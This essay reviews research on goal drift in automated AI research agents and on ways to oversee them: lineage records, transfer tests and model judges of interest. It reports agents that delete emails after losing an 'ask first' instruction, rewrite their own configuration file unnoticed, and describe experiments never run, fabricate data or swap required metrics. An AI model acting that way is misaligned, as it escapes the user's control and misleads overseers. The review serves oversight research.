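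In the battery project, commitment drift would mean that the system's notes no longer contain the aim of finding better materials. Binding drift would mean that the notes might still contain the aim "find crystals that conduct ions well", but the system applies the word "crystals" to any graph in its abstract class, including graphs that no crystal has. A similarity score could detect the first problem but would probably miss the second, because the notes would still contain all the right words. The laboratory would have to check the graphs themselves to detect binding drift.

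The distinction is useful, but the evidence for it is thin. Arjmandi's agent played puzzle games while ordinary code stored its plan and kept it on track. The agent never abandoned the plan while the plan store was on, but when it was off, the agent abandoned the plan at essentially every step in the two runs where this could be measured. However, in those two runs the software worked out the plan in the background and never showed it to the agent, so the agent would be expected not to follow it. Binding drift didn't appear, because code checked what each action was aimed at. The agent also completed no levels in 52 runs.

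### Agents that keep running

Sheth and colleagues describe a more lifelike example of a lost instruction. OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, had been told to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when its working memory filled up and was compressed. It started deleting a user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. In Arjmandi's terms this was commitment drift, and it happened during an ordinary task.

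They also describe an OpenClaw agent that set up a nightly job to add new instructions to SOUL.md, a file that configures the agent's own behaviour. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. Some OpenClaw add-ons also let agents rewrite their prompts and memory without asking the user.

Sheth and colleagues say that behaviour on Moltbook, a large online community of AI agents, has drifted over time and adapted to incentives. Their accounts of SOUL.md and Moltbook are brief and second-hand, citing CrewClaw for the first and Feng and colleagues for the second. A change in behaviour does not by itself establish drift in the wider sense, since the new behaviour might suit the users just as well or better. These cases are best treated as reports that such changes happen, and they don't show how often.

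The practical lesson of the SOUL.md case is that any distance measure should use a copy of the original goal that the agent cannot change. If an agent can edit the text that states its goal, a monitor that compares the agent's work with the current text will find nothing wrong.

### Automated research on a set question

Most AI systems that do research don't choose their own field. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) points out that people give the AI Scientist, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, a subfield to work in. Other systems start from a particular paper or a goal that scientists set. This leaves little room for their research agendas to drift.

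Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the first version independently. They gave it working code for a simple recommender system, two starting ideas, and the aim of using less energy. It added ten ideas of its own, but coding errors stopped five of the 12 experiments from running. It also stayed very close to the original code, adding only 8% to its length on average in the first round of changes.

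One of the resulting papers announced an energy-efficient algorithm on the evidence that its predictions had become more accurate and training took 115 seconds instead of 116, although memory use had gone up. In another experiment, the system planned to compare four settings but ran only one.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) call the energy case "objective drift" in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, though they describe it as a case about training neural networks. The label is understandable, because the paper in that case measured success by something other than what the researchers had asked for. But the paper was still about energy-efficient recommender systems, as requested, so a similarity monitor would have rated it almost identical to the request.

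The successor, AI Scientist-v2, no longer needs a code template, and one of three papers it generated scored above the acceptance threshold at a machine-learning workshop in 2025. It can still describe work that it didn't do. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the example of a paper that described using standard simulation software for particle physics, when the code had actually made up data and fitted a simple formula to it. Agents that search the literature and write reports have a related problem with citations. Rasheed and colleagues cite an audit in which only 40% to 80% of these citations were accurate, depending on the system.

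The broadest survey of these failures is Fei, Liu and colleagues' *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026). They turned 100 published papers into tasks that describe what was known and what remained puzzling but leave the method open. Eight combinations of model and software attempted every task, for 800 runs in total. An AI judge, whose labels agreed well with human experts', then checked each run for 45 kinds of failure.

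Goal drift is one of the 45 kinds of failure, but the most common ones were different. In 82.5% of runs, the agent found a serious flaw in its own work, wrote it down, and reported the conclusion anyway. In 72.1%, the code didn't match the method the agent described. In 68.1%, the agent replaced the measure the task required with one it could do well on.

The last of these comes closest to drift. A milder version occurred in one run, where the measure stayed the same but the agent worked on the wrong problem. The agent was scored on its average across six problems, and one score of −12.1 was pulling that average far down. The agent recognised this but made only one more attempt at that problem. It then used its remaining effort to raise its score from 0.38 to 0.79 on a problem it had already solved well. This looks like the streetlight effect. The list of problems was fixed here, but in a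 project without a fixed list, the same habit could gradually change what the project was about.

The two agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also followed their instructions less and less as the runs went on. Both final papers exceeded the length limits, and only one agent used the paid review tool the researchers had provided. Yet both agents stayed close to the research questions, so an agent can apparently stop following some instructions while staying on topic.

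### What systems study when they have more choice

The best record of an AI system's topics over time covers FARS, the Fully Automated Research System, which started in February 2026 and produced over 166 papers in more than 417 hours. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, traced the topics of the first 103. Broad themes stayed active throughout, while narrower topics tended to appear in short bursts. Later papers spread into parts of the topic map that had been nearly empty, although Pal and Mueller had expected the papers to cluster increasingly tightly.

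That could be healthy exploration or the beginning of drift, and the map can't show which. Pal and Mueller didn't measure distance from an original goal or ask people whether the later topics were worth studying. An AI reviewer gave the quality scores. Pal and Mueller warn that the map's layout depends on technical choices. Some spreading is expected anyway, because new papers on a sparse map will often land in a gap.

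A change of topic may also come from the people running the system. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, AI agents picked the question within a broad area. Over 13 development runs, changes to the description of that area coincided with large shifts in the subjects of the questions and papers. Someone who plotted those subjects without knowing that the description had changed could easily have mistaken the shifts for drift.

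Several other studies found systems that explored too little. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026), ideas from AI agents were more alike than human papers from the same research areas. The agents' ideas had a breadth of 0.554, compared with 0.599 for the human papers, a modest difference of 7.5%.

The narrowing may be stronger in systems that repeatedly edit code and test the result. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes such systems settling on a small set of edits that reliably raise the score, sometimes without improving the underlying system. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that, without outside direction, such systems tend to keep refining their current best version. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent worked on neural network designs for weeks. It came to favor its earlier choices, followed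 recent successes, and avoided risks after a bold idea failed.

Part of this is expected from any search that follows a score, as the mazes showed. It also doesn't always happen. *EvoSci* (2026) measured how similar an AI system's ideas were within each round and from one round to the next, and found that the ideas converged for some topics and kept fluctuating for others.

Narrowing can be a form of drift if it lasts, but it keeps the work close to the original topic, so a monitor that measures distance from the original goal would probably miss it.

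### A goal that changed along the way

*MatHarness* (Fei, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the one behind the 800 runs, describes a system whose goal is allowed to change. The team ran it for several weeks on copper-zinc catalysts, which industry uses to make methanol. They wanted to know which molecules formed during the reaction draw zinc atoms to the surface of the metal and which drive them away.

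A separate AI auditor checks at important points whether, among other things, the current goal is still connected to the original one and whether evidence or a human instruction supports any change in the goal. This is close to the outer loop that Wang and colleagues proposed, but it has been built.

During the run, the plan changed six times and the goal twice. The more interesting goal change was from asking which molecules move the zinc to asking how the molecules and the shape of the crystal surface together determine where the zinc sits. In an appendix, this change is credited to MatHarness and described as "evidence-driven goal evolution rather than uncontrolled research drift".

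But the paper's log of human interventions lists both changes of goal as steering by people. The change was also modest, since the original objective already included a comparison across different crystal surfaces. The run shows people and an AI system revising a goal together, so it doesn't show that an AI system can responsibly revise its own goal. People intervened 16 times, and nine of those interventions were decisions or approvals at points where the project could go in different directions.

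Part of the evidence for the new goal was also misleading. The system had found that one molecule, formate, drew zinc to one type of surface and drove it away from another. The auditor noticed that the two cases also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. When the system repeated the calculations at matched coverage, it found that sparse formate drew zinc to both surfaces. The shape of the surface still mattered because it determined how much formate was needed to reverse the effect, so the new question remained valid.

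The auditor caught the mistake before the claim reached the final paper, which is encouraging, but a single run can't show how often it would catch such mistakes. The case also shows that a change of goal can look well supported when people approve it and less so a week later. It would help if overseers recorded which findings justified a new question and reviewed them if any failed.

### How much of this is drift in a research agenda?

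Very little drift has been seen in open-ended AI research, and none conclusively. The trading agents, the email agents and the systems that wrote nearly all the automated papers had fixed tasks, which they either strayed from or did badly. FARS had more freedom, but nobody has checked whether its later topics mattered less to people. The agent that ended up working on prompt benchmarks was a hypothetical example from Wang and colleagues.

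Station probably still comes closest to an observed case of drift. Its agents worked on directions that human researchers found unpromising, but it isn't clear that they drifted away from priorities they once shared with those researchers. Their priorities may have been different from the start.

Drift may still be common. Researchers have mostly studied systems that work on a set question for days or weeks, and a slow change of agenda would hardly show up under those conditions. On the evidence so far, the assumed 90% detection rate looks too high, because the best-documented failures, such as swapping the measure of success or endlessly refining one design, leave the subject of the work almost unchanged.

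## Can lineage and later use show which detours were worth taking?

An overseer who can't tell whether a theorem about graphs will ever matter can wait and see what people and other systems build on it. An artifact's value then depends on its descendants, however remote from the goal it looked at first. This fits the idea of a productive detour much better than goal distance does, because whether a detour was productive also depends on what came later. The drawback is that the overseer can't judge the artifact until others have had time to build on it.

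Judging artifacts this way requires a record of where each one came from. When the system produces something new, it stores an identifier for it, the identifier of the parent it started from, the change it made and any test results. Software can then follow the parents back to the first artifact, as researchers did for the Skull, or work forwards to list every descendant. Reconstructing this record afterwards is much harder. If the battery system's notes mention earlier notes only in passing, somebody will have to guess which of them the system used.

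### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, kept such a record for a growing archive of coding agents. Each agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, which includes its prompts, tools and way of working. The first agent could only run commands and edit files. The search then repeated four steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive.
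2. Have a language model read the parent's logs from a coding benchmark and suggest an improvement.
3. Have the parent make that improvement to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child that scores worse than its parent therefore stays in the archive and can have children of its own. An agent's chance of becoming a parent depends on α, the share of tasks it solves, and n, the number of working children it already has:

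weight = [1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5)))] × [1 / (1 + n)]

The first factor favours agents with high scores, and the second favours agents with few children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so the search is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

After 80 iterations, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with less freedom to return to earlier agents, and tested all of them on a second benchmark, Polyglot:

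| Version | Which agent it modifies | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Any agent in the archive, by weight | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy | The best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Letting the search return to its best earlier agent closes more than half of the gap between the top and bottom rows. The rest of the improvement seems to come from letting it build on weaker agents too. But Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on Polyglot, so the exact size of each gap is uncertain.

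In the best agent's lineage on SWE-bench, the agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents. A search that discarded every agent that scored below its parent would have lost this lineage. Part of each drop may be noise, because agents outside the top ranks attempted at most 60 tasks. With 60 tasks, an agent whose true success rate is 25% will often score five or six percentage points too high or too low.

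These ancestors scored poorly, but they were all attempting coding tasks, so the experiment supports tolerating poor scores more directly than it supports tolerating a change of subject.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether an agent's score predicts how good its descendants will be. They borrow the biological term "clade" for an agent together with all its descendants, and define an agent's clade metaproductivity (CMP) as:

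CMP(a) = E[the highest U(a′) for any a′ in C(a)]

Here C(a) is the clade of agent a when the search ends, U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E averages over the ways the search might go. In other words, CMP is how good the best member of this family is likely to be once the budget runs out. Nobody can observe that halfway through, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling all the tests that the clade has taken so far:

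estimated CMP = passes in the clade / (passes + failures in the clade)

Suppose a first agent has two children, A and B, and every later agent attempts ten tasks:

| Agent | Parent | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| A | First agent | 6 |
| A1 | A | 5 |
| A2 | A | 5 |
| B | First agent | 3 |
| B1 | B | 6 |
| B2 | B1 | 9 |

A's own score is twice B's. But A's clade has passed 16 of 30 tests (0.53), while B's has passed 18 of 30 (0.60). A's best descendant passed five tasks and B's passed nine, so B was the better parent.

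The estimate can disagree with the definition because it is an average, while the definition concerns the best member. If B had two more children that passed one task each, its clade's estimate would drop to 20 of 50, or 0.40, although B2 would be as good as before. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well, so they count for more in the pool.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues used the finished trees to measure how well each guide works. They found the best score among each agent's descendants and calculated how closely it matched the number each search had used to choose parents. SICA, in the table, is a similar system that always modifies the best agent so far.

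| Guide | Correlation on SWE-bench | Correlation on Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score (SICA) | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score (Darwin Gödel Machine) | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Clade estimate (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 0.78 | 0.63 |

A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring these figures shows that an agent's own score accounted for only about 8% to 20% of the variation in its best descendant's performance. For the clade estimate, the team left out the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contained the best descendant, since the estimate would otherwise have included some of the results it was meant to predict.

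The comparison still gives the clade estimate an advantage, because that estimate uses other descendants' results, which come later than the agent's own score. The comparison shows that related agents' results are informative about one another, but not that anyone could have picked B before B had children. For an agent without children, the clade estimate is its own score.

As a search method, it did slightly better than its predecessor, the Darwin Gödel Machine, with less computing. Its best agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task set, compared with 53.3% for the predecessor, a difference of two tasks. It used 517 CPU-hours instead of 1,231, though part of that reduction came from more efficient scheduling.

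### Trying a result somewhere else

An overseer can get an earlier sign of usefulness by testing an artifact on other existing problems. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) built such tests into the search in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker and trains one walker on each course. At regular intervals, it also tries the walkers from all the other courses on each course, and replaces that course's walker if another does better. In three runs, between 49% and 54% of these trials led to a replacement.

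One walker had learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. POET then created a course with small stumps and put a copy of the walker there, where it kept stumbling until it learned to stand and jump. POET then tested this second walker on the flat course, and it replaced the first. The second walker eventually scored 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker with the same amount of computing. When the team trained the crouching walker only on flat ground for 3,000 iterations, its gait hardly changed.

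Practising on stumps looks like a waste of time if the aim is to cross flat ground, so this is a small but fully documented example of a productive detour. Transfer also mattered to the whole search, since POET solved none of the courses in the hardest category in three runs without it.

The battery laboratory could borrow this idea by passing the graph theorems to its other projects and seeing whether any project improves. This is easier in POET, where any walker can run on any course without changes, whereas somebody would have to turn a theorem into a tool before a chemist could try it. A failed transfer would also show only that the theorem didn't help with the problems the laboratory already had.

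### Harmful mutations with a complete record

Evolutionary biologists are also interested in steps that make things worse before they get better. Covert and colleagues point out that it is hard to follow the effect and fate of every mutation in living organisms. Digital organisms make this possible. The biologist Richard Lenski adopted digital organisms that *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) describes as pieces of computer code that copy themselves, mutate and compete.

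In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Lenski and three co-authors rewarded such programs for carrying out logic operations. The hardest operation evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations also earned rewards, and in none of 50 when only the hardest one did. The complete ancestries showed that some mutations were harmful at first but later served as stepping stones. No particular simpler operation was essential, so a step's presence on the successful route doesn't show that the search needed it.

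In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) compared ordinary populations with populations in which they allowed no harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness. This is stronger evidence than a drop in fitness along one successful lineage, because it compares outcomes with and without the harmful steps.

On his blog, Covert says it is extremely rare for a harmful mutation to turn out to be helpful, and impossible to predict which ones will. A harmful mutation is therefore not a promising sign in itself. A search may still do better if it tolerates some losses, though almost all of them will lead to no improvement.

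### Papers that had to wait

Citations give human science a rough equivalent of a lineage tree. *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (Ke, Ferrara and colleagues, 2015) used the citation histories of 22 million papers to study work that people recognised late. Its "beauty coefficient" compares a paper's yearly citations with a straight line drawn from its first year to its peak. For each year, it divides the gap between the line and the actual number by the actual number (or by 1 if there were no citations), then adds up the results.

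Suppose a paper gets no citations in its year of publication or the next nine years, then ten the year after. The line rises by one each year, so the gaps are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and the coefficient is 45. A paper whose citations rose by one each year would score 0.

Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between ordinary papers and "sleeping beauties", which are rarely cited for years and then cited heavily. Most papers scored low on their measure of delayed recognition, but many high-scoring papers only began to attract attention more than 50 years after publication, and the most extreme cases often became important in a different field. A 1901 paper by the statistician Karl Pearson went more than a century before it was widely cited. Any review of the battery project that counts citations after three years would miss discoveries like these.

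Cases of delayed recognition are a poor reason to expect that neglected work will eventually prove worthwhile. *Identifying “hot papers” and papers with “delayed recognition” in large-scale datasets* describes an earlier count, which used fixed cut-offs and found that only 1.3 papers in 10,000 went from early neglect to many citations. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, the chance that a deeply neglected paper will start to be widely cited also falls rapidly the longer it has been neglected. Each further year of neglect is therefore some evidence against a line of work, though never conclusive evidence.

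Citations between papers show only that other researchers used the work, while patents are closer to practical use. In *The Dual Frontier* (2017), Ahmadpoor and Jones traced chains of citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. About 80% of the articles that had received any citations were linked to a later patent, usually through two to four citations. This suggests that research with no visible application is often connected to one. But a chain of four citations is a loose connection and doesn't show that the invention depended on the first paper.

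Researchers can reach opposite conclusions by tracing such connections differently. In the 1960s, the US Defense Department's Project Hindsight examined about 700 research contributions to 20 weapon systems and judged that fewer than 1% came from undirected science. The National Science Foundation's 1968 TRACES study examined the origins of five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, and attributed about 70% of the key events to research with no practical mission.

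Much of the difference probably comes from how far back each study looked, about 20 years for Hindsight and about 50 for TRACES. They also chose different kinds of innovation, and each result suited the agency that paid for it. A laboratory that wants to use lineage as evidence should therefore decide how far back to trace, and what counts as a contribution, before it sees the results.

### Ideas that found a second use

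Biologists call a trait an exaptation if it evolved for one function and later became important for another. Some jaw bones, for example, became part of the mammalian middle ear. *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) argues that scientific progress often works the same way. Joel Lehman, who helped develop novelty search, is a co-author.

Their examples come mostly from AI. Graphics processors, designed to draw images quickly, made it practical to train large neural networks. U-Net, a network designed to mark out structures in medical images, became the core of many image generators. The mathematics behind backpropagation first appeared in a 1970 thesis that was about rounding errors and didn't mention neural networks.

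They argue that judging all research by benchmark scores imposes an "exaptation tax", because ideas that are valuable in other ways get dropped before anyone discovers that value. Yet most of these examples, like vacuum tubes, already had a use before their later one was found. Their closest parallel to the graph theorems is Riemann's geometry of 1854, which had no physical application until general relativity 60 years later.

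The paper considers the objection that the tax can't be tested because nobody can observe the innovations a selection rule has prevented. It accepts that specific losses are unobservable, but compares the situation to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. The comparison supports keeping some variety, but it doesn't help an overseer decide how much or which kinds.

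Lotfi and colleagues say they cannot tell a sleeping beauty from work that deserves to be ignored, and do not claim to. They propose protecting unusual work for a limited period, as long as it meets some standard such as rigour or conceptual clarity, and tracking its results afterwards.

### Lines that never had a chance

In the invented tree of coding agents, B's family overtakes A's only because of B2. Before B2 existed, B and B1 had passed 9 of 20 tests, or 0.45, compared with 0.53 for A's family. An overseer who stopped the line at that point would have recorded B as a failure and could not have discovered the mistake from the record.

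Lineage records are biased toward lines that looked promising whenever those lines get more resources, because the other lines have fewer chances to produce a good descendant. An overseer can correct for some of this bias by comparing lines of the same age and by counting a line that somebody stopped early as unknown. A better remedy would be to guarantee a few randomly chosen lines a set number of descendants, though this takes computing time away from lines that look better.

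A large family of agents is more likely to include one that scores well by luck. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that if 100 agents are equally good and their test errors are independent, the best score will on average be 2.5 standard deviations too high. For agents that solve half their tasks on a 60-task test, that is about 16 percentage points. Researchers should therefore give the best descendant a fresh test before crediting its ancestors.

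Forecasts might shorten the wait. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) uses a model to predict the effect of a proposed change before a coding agent makes it. The researchers measured the average quality of all descendants over 40 generations, including complete failures, so the result doesn't reflect only the winners. In the median run, guidance from these predictions raised the average from 17.0% to 29.5% on a ten-task test. But the model has many past examples of how changes affect an agent's coding to learn from, and nobody has a comparable record of abstract theorems and the products they eventually led to.

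### Dividing the credit

A tree gives every artifact one parent, but most ideas have several. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent that failed a task studies how an agent from another lineage solved it, then improves its own code. The system attaches the resulting child only to the lineage of the agent that failed, so if the child does well, the clade estimate rises for that agent but not for the agent that solved the task.

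Recording every source would fix the omission, but it wouldn't show how to divide the credit. The first agent in an archive is an ancestor of everything after it, so it could be credited with every success. An ancestor may also have made no difference. If the battery system would have found the same material without the graph theorems, the theorems were part of its lineage but weren't needed for the discovery.

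Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in systems that improve themselves. A later agent may produce better children because it has become better at making improvements or because it starts from better code, and a single run can't show which. They recommend a swap test, in which an earlier and a later version of the improvement procedure start from identical code with the same budget. Only four of the 26 studies that claimed a better improvement procedure made this comparison.

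The same approach could test a detour. A laboratory could restore the battery system to its state in week two, then run several copies that are allowed to work on graphs and several that aren't. This is an advantage of studying AI systems, since historians of science can't rerun the twentieth century without Riemann's geometry. Repeated runs are expensive, though. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and only 22% of the 90 self-improvement studies that Chen and colleagues examined tested the results of at least two full runs.

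### Whose use counts?

The Huxley-Gödel Machine can rate an agent by pooling its descendants' results because every agent takes the same kind of coding test. An agent that does poorly on the test can still rate well if its descendants do better. But a descendant that was useless at coding and excellent at chemistry would lower its family's score, so the method still selects lines by the original goal, only a few generations later.

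Changing the tasks doesn't fully remove this problem. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine to other work, such as grading Olympiad mathematics, but *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the main *Hyperagents* experiments keep the range of tasks and the outer evaluation fixed. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) changes the benchmark along with the agents, but it still needed a separate, fixed set of 244 problems to compare generations.

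Counting descendants without the benchmark would be worse. Suppose the battery system's first graph theorem leads to 40 more, each building on the last. We would expect to see this whether the work was heading towards a useful test for crystals or the system had stopped working towards better batteries. The number of descendants inside the project would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and it could mislead an overseer who took it for success. Use by people or projects that didn't produce the work is much better evidence, because they have their own goals and so have reason to choose work that helps.

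The battery laboratory could look for such use before anyone builds a battery. It already knows how easily ions move through the first week's compounds. It could run two copies of its screening program with the same amount of computing, give only one of them the graph theorems, and see which ranks the compounds more accurately. If the theorems help, the detour has already produced something a chemist can use. The laboratory would learn less from a negative result, because the theorems may need more work or may later help with a problem that nobody in the laboratory has.

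## Can AI models judge what people would find interesting?

It can take years before anyone uses a result, so an overseer may want an opinion now on whether the work looks promising. Stanley and Lehman suggest pursuing what is interesting instead of a distant goal, and Picbreeder's users judged for themselves what was interesting. But an AI research system can produce far more candidates than a laboratory's staff can look at.

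Researchers have therefore tried using a model of interestingness to make the choice. This model judges whether people would find an artifact new and worthwhile. It is a foundation model, meaning a large, general-purpose AI model trained on vast amounts of human writing or pictures. If it judged well, a low rating would be a sign of drift that didn't depend on resemblance to the original goal.

### Choosing tasks by interest

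*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) proposed having AI models judge which tasks people would find interesting, for agents that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds. Stanley is a co-author, so the idea comes from defenders of the stepping-stone argument. An agent in these worlds can attempt endless tasks, and earlier methods favoured those on which its success rate was changing fastest. This avoids tasks that are too easy or too hard, but it can leave a household robot rearranging the silverware forever, because every new arrangement is slightly different and can be learned.

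Earlier researchers had written formulas for novelty or interest, but agents often found trivial ways to score well on them. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to judge interest instead. They told the model that the agent should learn as many "interestingly different" skills as possible, described the world, and listed the tasks the agent already did well. They also gave it a few examples of how to choose. The model then labeled other tasks interesting or boring, and the software multiplied the weight of each boring task by 0.001.

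Suppose learning progress alone gives "make a stone pickaxe" a weight of 0.2, and "collect seven pieces of wood" and "collect eight pieces of wood" weights of 0.4 each. If the model labels both wood tasks boring, their weights drop to 0.0004 each, and the agent practises making the pickaxe more than 99% of the time.

The table shows the median number of tasks that agents learned over ten runs:

| Simulated world | Random tasks | Learning progress only | Learning progress and interest |
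|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, a 2D version of Minecraft | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI, a grid of small rooms | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR, a realistic kitchen | 0 | 2 | 13 |

These were good results for 2023, when the judges were GPT-3 and GPT-4. But in Crafter, Zhang and colleagues had already decided which 15 tasks were interesting, and they made the boring ones mainly by changing a number. The model only had to recognize that collecting eight pieces of wood is much like collecting seven. Spotting repetition is easier than seeing promise in something odd, like the donut among the Skull's ancestors. In the kitchen, GPT-4 invented the tasks, while the other two methods used random ones that were often too hard. The gap between the methods there partly reflects this difference in difficulty.

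Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, had language models write the simulated worlds as well. Their system repeats these steps:

1. Pick a random task from the archive and retrieve the tasks most like it, including failed ones.
2. Show these to a language model and ask for a new task that is interesting and learnable.
3. Have a model write the code for the world and the reward.
4. Ask a model whether the task is interestingly new compared with its nearest neighbours in the archive, and discard it if not.
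5. Train a simulated robot on the task, and store the task as solved or failed.

The system started from three simple tasks without moving objects and later generated tasks with moving platforms, levers and ball games. Its tasks were significantly more varied than those from versions that lacked the archive or were not asked for interesting tasks.

It also did better on a measure of progress that counts the new tasks that the robot eventually solves and that a foundation model rates as interesting. A system that already uses a foundation model's ratings of interest to select tasks has an advantage on that measure, whatever people think of the tasks. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to check the software's judgments of whether the robot had completed a task, and they agreed with it 73% of the time, but this did not test its judgments of interest. In the run they show in detail, the interest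 check rejected only one of 23 tasks.

### Models in place of Picbreeder's users

Picbreeder is a harder test because there is already a record of what people chose. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site for *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) and replaced its users with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that can interpret images.

In each session, an agent saw 100 images from the archive, including top-rated, recent and random ones. It branched from one of them or started from scratch. In each of 20 generations, it chose parents from 15 images, and at the end it published one image with a title. Fresh copies of the model rated published images from 1 to 5. Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and the team ran every setting with six random seeds.

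Earle and colleagues fixed the length of the sessions because agents that could publish at will did so almost immediately and treated minor variations as worth sharing. The researchers also instructed the agents to evolve images resembling familiar objects, a loose goal that the original site didn't set.

Four measures compare the archives:

- Semantic recall takes 1,824 everyday nouns, finds the image that best matches each one, and combines the match scores. It is high when the archive contains recognisable pictures of many things.
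- Visual coverage picks 100 images that are as different as possible and places a sphere around each one in an embedding space. It then enlarges all the spheres equally until they contain every image. The final radius is the score, so a more varied archive scores higher.
- Semantic coverage does the same with one-sentence captions that Gemini writes for the images.
- Tree balance is low when agents keep branching from the same few images.

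| Archive | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Every choice random | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Default agents | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| A quarter of selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| No memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Ten steps of memory | 0.079 | 0.512 | 0.661 | 0.331 |
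| Full memory | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |

The default agents could see the current step of their session and the one before. Their images looked more like real objects than randomly bred ones, but were hardly more varied, and the agents kept returning to the same subjects, such as foxes and fish bones. Replacing a quarter of their selections with random ones made the archives more varied without making the images less recognisable. Replacing a larger share did make them less recognisable.

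Agents with no memory published the same image again and again. Letting them remember one earlier step largely fixed this, but more memory mostly reduced variety. Agents with full memory recovered some variety, but they were also instructed to explain how their image differed from others in the archive, so the memory may not be the cause.

With ten steps of memory, several archives filled with near-photorealistic views of the top of a soda can. The team's project page, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, shows the top-rated images from one such run, with titles like "Pop Top" and "Aluminum Can Top". They are almost identical, and each has the maximum rating of 5.00. A person might well have admired the first can but would probably have lost interest after seeing many more like it. The ratings may also have helped the cans spread, because every new agent saw some of the top-rated images before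 it chose where to start.

A newer model did not solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and kept returning to mushroom-like shapes.

### A high diversity score for unreadable images

Picbreeder's users had varied tastes. To imitate this, Earle and colleagues had a language model write short personalities, such as a preference for images that evoke the smell of campfire smoke, and gave one to each agent. With only ten personalities, agents tended to stay in their own parts of the archive. One agent looking for the red of terracotta published a long series of nearly identical red squares.

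With 1,000 personalities, the archives scored slightly above the human archive on semantic coverage, though the difference was well within the margin of error. But 10% to 20% of their images were dense, mostly grey patterns that people can't interpret. The other settings had almost no such images.

The patterns helped raise the diversity score. An image with no clear subject can get almost any caption, so a set of such images can look very diverse once Gemini has described them. If 10% to 20% of an archive of 2,000 images are patterns, that is 200 to 400 images. Only 100 images are at the centres of the spheres, so the patterns alone could have determined much of the score.

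The agents weren't trying to raise this score, which the team calculated afterwards. They seem to have picked the patterns because Gemini recognised something in them that fitted the agents' personalities. Gemini also wrote the captions, so the score probably missed the same errors that affected the agents' choices. Earle and colleagues compare the patterns to adversarial images, in which a network confidently recognises something that people can't see.

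An overseer who saw only the four scores would have judged these archives the closest to human quality on semantic coverage, but would have noticed the problem after looking at a few dozen images.

### Two routes to a car

People and models each bred a picture of a car. In the published images that led to the people's car, a face became an eye, then a frog, then a car. The models' route began with an abstract bird and went through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Earle and colleagues say that people seem to take larger steps in meaning than models do from one published image to the next.

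If someone had set "a car" as the goal, a distance monitor would have scored the models' route higher, because it reached car parts early and stayed with them. Yet the human archive was more varied and its images were sharper. The soda cans are a stronger example, since each one was extremely close to the last. Staying close to a goal or to earlier work therefore doesn't prove that a search is healthy.

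The two cars are only one comparison, and the instruction to evolve familiar objects probably kept the models closer to things people can name. The models also titled their own pictures. One agent called an ambiguous picture "Driver's Seat", so part of the apparent closeness may come from the titles. The same could happen in research if the battery system described a graph theorem as "a step towards ion transport" and a monitor read only the description.

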